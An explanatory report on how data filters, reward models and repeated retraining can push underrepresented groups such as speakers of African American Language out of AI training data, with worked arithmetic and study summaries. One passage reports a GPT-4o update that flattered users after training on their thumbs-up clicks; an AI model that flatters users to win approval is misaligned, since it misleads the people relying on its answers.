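# How biased evaluation and repeated training can push underrepresented groups out of AI systems

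## The loop, and the terms needed to follow it

Modern AI systems, from chatbots to the programs that banks use to score loan applications, learn from examples, and they tend to work less well for groups that supply few of those examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), general-purpose models tend to do less well in languages other than English, which make up a smaller part of their training data. Developers usually retrain their systems, partly on data that earlier versions helped to produce, and they use some standard of quality to choose data, grade answers and pick a version to release. If that standard puts a small group at a disadvantage, it can shrink the group's share of the data for the next version, and shrink it again for the one after. Whether this happens depends largely on how data pass from one version to the next, and a bias measured today may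 be stable, growing or shrinking.

### One training round

A training round is one cycle of collecting data, training a model and putting it to use. For a chatbot, it begins with a large collection of text from the internet. Developers remove duplicates and harmful material, and they may also run a quality filter, a program that keeps or discards text before training. They then use the remaining text for pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and picks up general patterns.

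Post-training comes next. People, or existing models, write ideal answers for the new model to imitate. The developer then gives the model prompts, scores its replies, and adjusts it so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores can come from a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons of answers, or from an AI judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. This process produces one or more candidate versions. The developer tests them and releases one, people use it, and their chats, ratings and complaints go back to the developer.

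OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such round that went wrong. It produced an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that reached users in late April 2025 and flattered them so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so data from earlier use became training material. Before launch, the update did well on standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, which OpenAI judged by aggregate measures such as those same clicks. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the good results. User approval affected the round twice, as a score in training and as a test for release. The episode did not concern underrepresented groups, but a small group's reactions would hardly affect aggregate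 measures like these.

Users' chats also become training data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025 and found that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. These policies only show what the companies allow themselves to do, so it remains unclear how much users' chats contribute to any given model.

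Real development is more complicated than a single loop, because stages overlap and developers often update a released model by fine-tuning it further without repeating all of pre-training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. One decision about which text to keep for pre-training can therefore affect several rounds of scoring and release.

An evaluation criterion is any rule or score that people use to decide which data, answers, people or model versions count as good. Such criteria are used at three points in the round. Before training, the quality filter applies them to text, which changes the group share. The group share is the fraction of the training data (or of the users) that comes from a given group. Reward models and AI judges apply criteria to answers, and can teach the model to avoid the way a group writes even when the group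 share stays the same. The release decision applies criteria to whole models, usually through test results and user trials.

What happens after release then reaches the next round by three routes:

- People whom the system serves badly may leave, and from then on the traces of use come from those who stayed.
- Decisions create records. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to that person, so it has no outcomes for the applicants it turned down. Researchers call data of this sort selective labels.
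- Developers train new models on the output of old ones, known as synthetic data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift towards it in post-training, where it saves human labour. Repeated training on model output can end in model collapse, the loss of rare cases and later of quality.

### A bias can exist, persist or grow

Suppose a group writes 20% of the text available for training, and a quality filter keeps 60% of the group's text and 80% of everyone else's. Out of every 100 documents, the filter keeps 12 of the group's 20 and 64 of the other 80. The group's share falls to 12/76, or 15.8%, so we can establish that a bias exists from a single round.

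If the developer builds a second and a third model, each from fresh text of which the group again writes 20%, the filter reduces the group's share to 15.8% each time. The bias persists but does not grow, because no round uses the output of an earlier one, so there is no feedback loop.

Things go differently if each round filters only what survived the last. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the ratio of the group's text to everyone else's. The odds start at 20/80, or 0.25, and every pass through the filter multiplies them by 60/80, or 0.75. After *n* rounds:

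odds = 0.25 × 0.75ⁿ, and group share = odds / (1 + odds)

After five rounds, the odds are about 0.059 and the share is 5.6%. The filter is exactly as biased in the fifth round as in the first, so the disadvantage grows here only because the path of the data has changed.

A developer can also take a middle course by mixing old and new text. If half of each round's pool is fresh text and the other half has the same make-up as the last round's survivors, the share falls by less each round and levels off near 12.8%.

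| Group share after round | All text fresh | Half fresh, half survivors | Survivors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 15.8% | 14.0% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 15.8% | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 12.9% | 5.6% |

After one round the three developers look identical, so an auditor who arrives then will find the bias but learn nothing about how it will change. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) criticizes many fairness audits for examining a model's output at only a single point in time.

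A smaller share of the text does not necessarily mean worse service, since 15.8% of a very large collection may still give a model plenty to learn from. Researchers call it representation disparity when a system performs well on average but poorly for a small group, and disparity amplification when that gap widens from one training round to the next. Showing amplification requires measuring the system's performance for each group over at least two rounds.

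### Five kinds of feedback loop

Machine-learning researchers were writing about these loops by the mid-2010s, at first as a maintenance problem. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which drew on experience at Google, describes two kinds. In a direct feedback loop, a model may influence the selection of its own future training data. A loop is hidden when two systems affect each other through the world, as when one program picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. The paper warns that both kinds are harder to detect when they work gradually.

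The fairness literature took up the idea within a few years. Baumann cites 2018 work on predictive policing and on lending, and a 2020 paper on "performative prediction", in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues gave what is now a standard definition in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), in which a model's decisions produce outcomes that affect the data for later training rounds.

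That definition covers mechanisms with little in common. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops by which part of the system a decision affects. They described the resulting biases using terms from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021). Representation bias means the data contain too little of some part of the population. Measurement bias means a recorded quantity is a poor proxy for the real one, or a worse proxy for some groups than for others. For example, "diagnosed with a disease" is a worse proxy for "has the disease" in a group whose cases doctors miss more often. Historical bias remains even when the data are perfectly accurate, because the world they describe is unequal.

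The differences matter for what a developer should do. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose program misses heart attacks in women because its training data includes too few women. She adds more women's records, and the program improves. Her colleague's program rates female job candidates too low because it learned from human ratings that did the same. When he adds more women's records, his program doesn't improve.

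| Loop | What the decision changes | Everyday example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that mishears them | Representation |
| Individual | The person | A news feed shifts a reader's political opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement |
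| Outcome | The result the system is trying to predict | A higher interest rate, set because default seemed likely, makes default likelier | Measurement |
| Model | Which cases enter the data for retraining | A hiring program learns about the skills only of those the firm hired | Representation |

Several loops can run at once. A lender's decisions may change a borrower's finances, credit score and chance of repayment, as well as the lender's own data and the pool of people who apply. But if a system collects the same data whatever it decides, there is no model loop, however often the developer retrains it.

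Two of the return routes described earlier fit clearly into the table. Users who leave create a sampling loop, and decisions that create records form a model loop, sometimes along with an outcome loop. Synthetic data are harder to place. They are closest to the model loop because they alter the training set, but Pagan and colleagues had loans, admissions and recommendations in mind, where a decision determines which real cases the system receives. A language model that generates its successor's training text produces the cases itself.

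None of the five loops necessarily makes matters worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated each one on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users, which recommends a single item to anyone whose predicted interest is high enough and retrains on the results. For the sampling loop, they began with 496 users from a group that was mostly interested in the item and 504 from a group that mostly was not. Users who got no recommendation left and were replaced, and the larger a group was at the time, the more likely the replacement was to come from it. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk to 89 users, and it stayed at that size.

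Some decline was close to inevitable because the only item on offer was one that most of the group did not want, so we can learn little about any real platform from the number 89. It is more interesting that the two groups began almost equal in size, and the loop itself created the underrepresentation before the process stabilized.

The feature loop had the opposite effect. The platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each new click corrected the record, and the error had nearly disappeared after 50,000 steps. The model loop's effect fell in between. Predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor much longer for the other, because the platform learned only from people to whom it had recommended the item. They eventually improved because a few members of the less interested group happened to have recorded interest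 high enough to receive the recommendation.

Engineers call a loop positive if it reinforces a change and negative if it dampens one, but these terms are easily confused with good and bad. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a system settles into a stable state and whether that state is acceptable. Veprikov (2024) takes up the same question in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, proving results about the long-run limits of repeated training under both kinds of feedback, but the experiments use only two artificial data sets.

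A loop can also distort the data developers use to test a model. Suresh and Guttag call it evaluation bias when the test data do not represent the people who will use the system. Pagan and colleagues point out that developers usually split new records at random between the training and test data, so a model loop that skews one will skew the other. For example, a lender may then test its model only on applicants it approved, and the test will miss the model's mistakes about people it wrongly refused.

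A system's average accuracy can rise when the people it serves badly stop using it. For example, suppose a voice assistant understands 95% of requests from native speakers and 70% of requests from non-native speakers. If non-native speakers make 20% of the requests, the average is 90%. If most of them give up and their share falls to 5%, the average rises to 93.75%, even though the assistant has not improved for anybody.

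Tests that follow a system through several rounds would catch some of this, but they are rare even where systems are constantly retrained. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for remedies tested either in a simulation with repeated retraining or on live users, and found 24. In an earlier survey they cite, 115 of 127 studies used offline tests and never updated the model.

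## Filters that decide which text a model learns from

Much of the public web is useless for training a language model: cookie notices, strings of search keywords, broken code, pornography. Nobody could read it all, so developers use programs to choose which text to keep. These programs work in different ways and throw out different people's text.

### How a classifier learns to recognise "good" text

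The best-known quality filter is the one OpenAI built for GPT-3, its language model of 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. The method has five steps:

1. Pick reference texts that seem good. OpenAI used Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.
2. Take a random sample of ordinary web pages for contrast.
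3. Train a classifier to tell the two piles apart.
4. Use the classifier to score every page under consideration.
5. Discard the pages that score below a threshold. OpenAI used a softer version, in which a low score only made a page less likely to get in.

The classifier in this case was a logistic regression. It attaches a weight to each word or short phrase, positive if the phrase is typical of the reference pile and negative if it is typical of the random one, and converts the total for a page into a probability:

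P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here xᵢ is how often phrase *i* occurs on the page, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. The rebuilt filter classified unseen text correctly about 92% of the time.

A page scores well if its wording resembles that of Wikipedia editors, published authors and the sites that Reddit users like, and nobody defines quality at any step. These groups are not a cross-section of the public. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male. In an open copy of the collection of pages linked from Reddit, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets supply the most.

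Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing such a filter would discard by scoring 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which gave them one kind of text by many kinds of people. They then compared the average scores of 968 schools with census and school data. Scores were higher for larger schools and for those in richer, better-educated or more urban areas. With the other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than one in an entirely urban county. Doubling local home values added only 1 point. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools, so wealth could account for only a small part of it.

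Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, an article wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The scores were also only weakly related to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. In essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did.

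GPT-3's filter is no longer used, but later work has kept parts of its approach. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes experiments with a classifier that recognises text Wikipedia would be likely to cite.

### Word lists, toxicity classifiers and language identification

Other filters look for text to exclude. The crudest use a word list and drop any document that contains a listed word, regardless of context. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, filtered it this way with a list that in practice was dominated by sexual terms. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran a list of hate terms over web pages. The most common matches included "slave" and "blacks", which also occur in histories of slavery.

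A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as abusive, so it can in principle take context into account, but it can also learn the labellers' prejudices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that racial and linguistic bias is common in these classifiers. Classifiers also differ in what they flag as toxic. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, one classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another flagged.

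Language identification can also exclude pages, though less obviously. A program estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the developer sets a cut-off. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the cut-off was 0.65 for FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A page can fall below the cut-off because it mixes languages or contains many names that the program misclassifies as foreign words.

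In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) compared ten filters, six for quality and four for language. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page, and ran the filters on another page from the same site. For most of the filters, they simulated a strict rule that keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages and a lenient rule that removes only the bottom 10%. A filter that favored no group would keep about 10% of each group's pages under the strict rule and remove about 10% under the lenient one.

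The real figures were much less even. Under the lenient rule, a GPT-3-style filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. Under the strict rule, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. A filter trained only on Wikipedia removed about 20% of the pages of people who called themselves "mama" or "momma", twice the average. All five of the quality filters that score text by its similarity to a reference collection removed slightly more pages from low-prestige occupations than from others.

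Geography mattered most for language identification. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a check for English. Part of the gap came from subject matter, since many of the Eastern Asian sites sold equipment. But after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic, pages linked to Asia still scored lowest on all four language filters.

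The researchers expected organisations, which have money for editors, to do better than private individuals, but nearly every filter favoured individuals. They also expected a country's scores to be linked to its gross domestic product, but found no significant link. Topic generally affected the scores more than who the page owners were or where they lived. The study leaves out race and gender because few people state them on such pages and guessing would risk errors.

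### Filters and African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied one of those missing groups, speakers of African American Language (AAL). AAL is a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, and it has its own grammar, such as the habitual "be" in "he be driving". They compared AAL with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety of American English usually treated as standard.

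Documents in African American Language (AAL) made up at most 0.18% of any of 12 open collections of training text, and the highest share was in a collection with relatively little filtering. C4 exists both with and without its word-list filter, which allows a direct comparison. The filter cut the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8%, but cut documents labelled as AAL from 447,000 to 281,000, or 37%. Some of the removed text was no loss to AAL speakers, because annotators found the unfiltered texts inappropriate or stereotyped more often than the filtered ones.

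Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAL and WME texts from the web. Thirteen of them, including the language and toxicity filters, gave the AAL texts a lower average score. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL.

The result is suggestive, but its labels are weak. A classifier developed on tweets labelled the web pages, and the filter test used those it gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL. Three AAL speakers checked C4 pages in that range and recognised features of AAL in fewer than a third. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter ought to reject. The AAL texts were also about a third shorter than the WME texts, and both the school newspaper study and *AboutMe* found that most quality filters give longer pages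 higher scores. Some of the gap between AAL and WME may therefore come from page length and junk pages rather than dialect.

### A case where the filters disagree

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that filters do not all disadvantage the same groups, so adding another filter does not necessarily reduce a group's share further. In five samples of about 103,000 web documents each, they identified the well-known people mentioned and looked up each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities in the West such as African Americans. They then measured the percentage of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

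| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity: Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity: fastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity: profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality: likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
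| Quality: likeness to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. C4's list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Both quality filters removed far more text, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men. The one trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

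Real pipelines use several filters in a row, and their combined effect can differ from the effect of any one filter. Before filtering, women made up 21.5% of all mentions. C4's word list alone would lower that to 21.2%, and the Reddit-based quality filter alone would raise it to 24.7%. If the two acted independently, using both would raise it to about 24.4%. An auditor who looked only at the word list would report that filtering makes women less visible, even though the pipeline as a whole would make them more visible.

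The evidence also doesn't show that quality filters are good for women. Mentions of women still fall by about a third. These mentions count the people written about, not the writers, and a page that mentions a woman may well have a male author. Some removals also matter more than others. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and toxicity filters removed most often was pornographic actor. The quality filters were poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based one kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

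None of the four studies trained a language model on the filtered text. They show changes in each group's share of the text, or in scores that would change that share, but not how much worse a model trained on that text would serve those groups.

### Filters trained on a model's ratings

Since about 2024, many developers have replaced hand-picked reference piles with ratings from a language model. They describe the text they want, have the model rate some pages, and train a small, fast classifier to imitate the ratings. Meta used Llama 2 in this way to help choose the training text for Llama 3, the next model in the series. Its researchers gave Llama 2 their quality requirements, used it to label the web documents that met them, and trained classifiers on the labels. They tried these classifiers on general web text, and used Llama 2's ratings to rank documents in other languages and to find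 pages with code and mathematics.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a filter that selects web pages for educational value. Researchers had a Llama 3 model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a classifier on those scores. They used it to cut FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, keeping only pages that scored at least 3, and released the result as FineWeb-Edu. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did markedly better on exam-style tests than models trained on other open web collections, which helps explain why the method spread quickly.

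The approach soon spread to other languages. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents an English and French model, used a Llama 3.1 model to grade the pages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic filter that reused FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions, in both the original English and translation. For the Turkish model in *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a language model rated about 6,000 documents, a mid-sized classifier learned from those ratings, and a faster classifier learned from about 480,000 of the mid-sized classifier's decisions. The two classifiers agreed on 94.4% of unseen documents, so the faster one very probably shares any biases the mid-sized one had.

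*MiniCPM4* (2025) includes textbook-style passages written by a language model among the "good" examples for its filter, so a web page can score higher for resembling model output. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) instructs its rating model to judge whether a document would help answer benchmark-style questions, so the tests used to compare finished models also influence the choice of training text.

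The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a current pipeline in unusual detail. Reflection started with 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, applying hand-checked rules on features such as document length left 14.9 trillion, and filtering with a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion. The classifier was trained on a language model's judgments of several hundred thousand documents. Reflection also used the classifier's scores to decide how often to repeat the remaining pages in training, up to about twice for the best. If a group's pages tend to score low, the classifier could remove some of them, and the rest could be repeated less often.

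Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the effect on two similar classifiers was larger. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Some of the fault lay with the original language-model ratings. Human annotators scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the model had, although the pages were chosen because rewriting had changed their scores so much. The study did not look at social groups, but a filter that rewards encyclopedic style will tend to disadvantage people who write in other ways.

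The AAL counts also show a drop after filtering. In Deas and colleagues' figures, AAL makes up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the version filtered for educational pages, roughly a thirtyfold drop. The same doubts about labels apply, and such a filter would remove song lyrics and chat in any dialect. Still, this is the largest fall in AAL's share between a collection and its filtered version in these figures.

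*QuRating* (2024), however, found that a filter based on a language model's ratings treated topics, occupations and regions in the *AboutMe* websites slightly more evenly than the older filters had. When it kept 10% of all pages, it kept, for example, 14% of medical sites and 7% of furniture and jewellery sites, whereas one older filter had kept 32% of news sites. Part of the difference may come from the selection rule, since the QuRating team drew pages at random with better odds for higher scores, while Lucy and colleagues took the top 10%.

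### Does the loop close?

Ratings by earlier models create a path from one training round to the next, but a path does not guarantee growth. Suppose the odds of meeting a group's text on the fresh web are *w*, and *rₙ* is the share of the group's text that the filter keeps in round *n* divided by the share it keeps of everyone else's. Then:

odds in the training data of round *n* = *w* × *rₙ*

In the earlier worked example, *r* stayed at 0.75. The bias can grow through the ratings only if *r* falls, meaning that a model trained on less of a group's writing rates that writing lower than its predecessor did.

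That could happen. Some filters score a page by how well a language model predicts its text, and if a developer fitted that model to already filtered text, the filter would favour more of the same. But models that follow written instructions may behave differently, because a newer and more capable one may understand an unfamiliar dialect better than its predecessor and rate it more fairly, in which case *r* would rise. Developers also check or correct the ratings. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) acknowledges that a language model's training data influence its labels, and describes adjusting some of them manually. Reflection tested its rating model against documents with clear quality labels, including well-written pages on taboo subjects.

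Reflection's method contains a second possible route. The company used an older classifier's scores to choose which documents its language model would label, and deliberately over-sampled pages with middling or high scores. Low-scoring pages were therefore scarcer among the examples for the replacement classifier. The selective labels problem is mild here because Reflection kept a base of ordinary web pages in the sample and could label any page it chose.

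All the evidence on groups comes from studies that ran filters only once over a fixed set of texts. Gururangan, Lucy, Deas, Stranisci and their colleagues each did this, as did the QuRating team and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz. No published study appears to follow any group's share of the text through repeated filtering. The closest is *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (2025), in which a small language model went through five generations of training on summaries that had passed an automatic quality filter. The summaries were of scientific papers, so the experiment offers little evidence about dialects or regions.

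Outsiders would struggle to reconstruct how a commercial model's filters have changed over time. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe filtering in generic terms and withhold the code. But researchers could run one useful test without any company's cooperation. They could give Llama 2, Llama 3 and later open models the same instructions and the same pages, half in AAL and half in WME with similar content and length, and check whether the gap in ratings widens from one generation to the next.

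## Reward models and AI judges that score a model's answers

In post-training, most developers score a model's answers using some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the scores on raters' choices. These scores may undervalue a small group's opinions or way of writing. Even if the scores are accurate, the training may exaggerate what the majority wants at the group's expense.

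### From comparisons to a trained model

The process starts from a reference model, usually one that already follows instructions. It produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, *r*. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

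P(a rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means raters split evenly, and a larger gap means a larger majority.

The developer then trains the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without the penalty, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. The model may also drift into strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. With the penalty, training tries to maximise:

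average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × e^(r/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A popular shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the comparisons, but it is designed to reach the same solution.

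### When 80% of raters prefer one answer

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. With only two possible answers, the solution is easiest to read in odds:

odds of A = reference odds of A × 4^(1/β)

If the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 1, the trained model gives A 80% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.5, it gives A 94.1% of the time. At 0.1, one of the values Xiao and colleagues tested, the odds of A exceed a million to one. In every case the reward model accurately reflects the 20% of raters who prefer the other answer, so any loss of their preference happens in the last step, when the model is trained on the reward model's scores.

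Repeated training has the same effect as a weaker penalty. If β stays at 1 but the developer runs several rounds, using each trained model as the reference for the next, the odds of A grow fourfold per round even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

| Round | Share of A, newest model as reference | Share of A, original reference kept | Chance that two answers from the newest model differ (first case) |
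|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 80% | 11% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% | 3% |

As in the filtering example, a constant bias multiplies the odds each time its output becomes the next input. The reward model would also have far fewer comparisons of A and B to learn from, because raters can express a preference between them only when they see both. By the third round, that happens in about 3% of pairs (last column), though those pairs would still split 80/20.

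The example assumes that the prompt does not reveal which kind of user is asking. If people who prefer B also write differently or mention something relevant about themselves, the reward model can learn a different gap between the scores of A and B for them than for everyone else, and the trained model can give each group the answer it prefers. The example also assumes that the 20% have different tastes and are not simply mistaken. If A is the correct dose of a medicine and B is an error, the model is right to always give A.

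Even for matters of taste, an 80/20 mix of answers is not obviously fair. Suppose 80 of 100 users prefer answer A and 20 prefer B. A model that always gives A satisfies 80 users. A model that randomly gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time satisfies, on average, 64 of the majority and 4 of the minority, or 68 in all. Matching the raters' proportions therefore satisfies 4 more minority users but 16 fewer majority users, unless the model can tell who is asking.

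### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training virtually ignores a minority preference. They trace it to the reference model, whose biases carry over into the trained model. At a β of 1, if raters split evenly but the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the trained model will also give A 90% of the time. If 80% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 31% of the time. The bias therefore favours whatever the reference model already tended to produce, even when most raters prefer something else.

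The researchers measured how lopsided reference models are by having two small ones, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, produce pairs of answers and comparing the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. One answer was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward models' preferences were much more spread out. The researchers suspect that length partly explains the imbalance. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer is almost always much less probable than a short one. If they are right, some of the imbalance has little to do with opinions.

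The correction replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety. The model's probability of giving an answer is then proportional to e^r alone, where r is the answer's reward, so an 80/20 split among raters gives an 80/20 split in the model whatever the reference model was like. With the first version, OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is, where lower is better) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. This happened because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, which the reward model had not been trained to score. A second version applies the new term only to answers that the reference model considers reasonably likely, and keeps the old penalty for the rest. It brought Llama-2-7B's preferences 29% closer to the reward model's and OPT-1.3B's 41% closer.

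Those percentages measure distance from the reward model, not from the preferences of any group of people. If the reward model undervalues a group's preferences, a model that matches it perfectly will undervalue them too.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a similar result about majorities and points out that training can also remove variety nobody objected to. If people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the trained model may still pick one nearly every time. In the formula above, a 55/45 split becomes 88/12 at a β of 0.1.

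### Which answers raters see, and who the raters are

Raters can choose only from the answers a model produces. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had written or edited to express different values, such as religious or secular advice for someone grieving. Their choices varied widely in every country.

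In English, almost all the answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' preferences. When a model produced four answers to a prompt, which is about the most that raters usually see, an answer with traditional values appeared in only 15% of the sets on average. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI judge classified these answers, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In Hindi, some models moved towards more traditional answers.

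Zhang and colleagues then trained models on existing comparisons and found that standard methods learned the missing preferences poorly. The models could produce traditional answers but did not do so by default. When the researchers asked one model for four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and training on such sets worked much better. They collected 233,319 comparisons this way and have published them.

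It is often impossible to check whether the raters are representative. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference data sets rarely record much about their raters. Companies have also selected raters for reasons that could favour some groups. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic's researchers chose people with strong writing skills, expecting them to judge answers better, but the raters' agreement rate was still only 63%.

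Training amplifies the bias of an unrepresentative rater pool. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but 5% of raters, and that everyone in it prefers B while everyone else prefers A. The fitted odds in favor of A are then 19 to 1, instead of the 4 to 1 that representative raters would produce. At a β of 0.5, the model gives B 0.3% of the time instead of 5.9%.

But raters from different groups do not always disagree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose between possible actions in described situations. All the demographic groups recorded chose actions showing a given trait at about the same rate. Some disagreement is also noise. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether something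 was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters this way also changes who gets a say, so developers should check which groups the removed raters came from.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes several views of what raters are for, and the importance of representation depends on which view one takes. If raters supply evidence, an unrepresentative pool is a problem mainly when it makes the evidence worse. If they have authority, as a kind of "mini-legislature" for everyone affected, leaving a group out is wrong even when including it wouldn't change the answers.

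*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to opinion surveys. When the groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. We might have expected the models to match well-educated, well-off people better. The rankings agreed closely for income groups (0.91) but not for ethnic groups (0.30), so the study does not support any general claim about race. Developers don't use reward models to answer survey questions, and a match on surveys may be a poor guide to how the models score ordinary replies.

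### Reward models and African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on dialect. It tested 17 reward models using 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. A program translated the prompts and answers from White Mainstream English (WME) into African American Language (AAL) by applying ten grammar rules and respelling words to reflect pronunciation.

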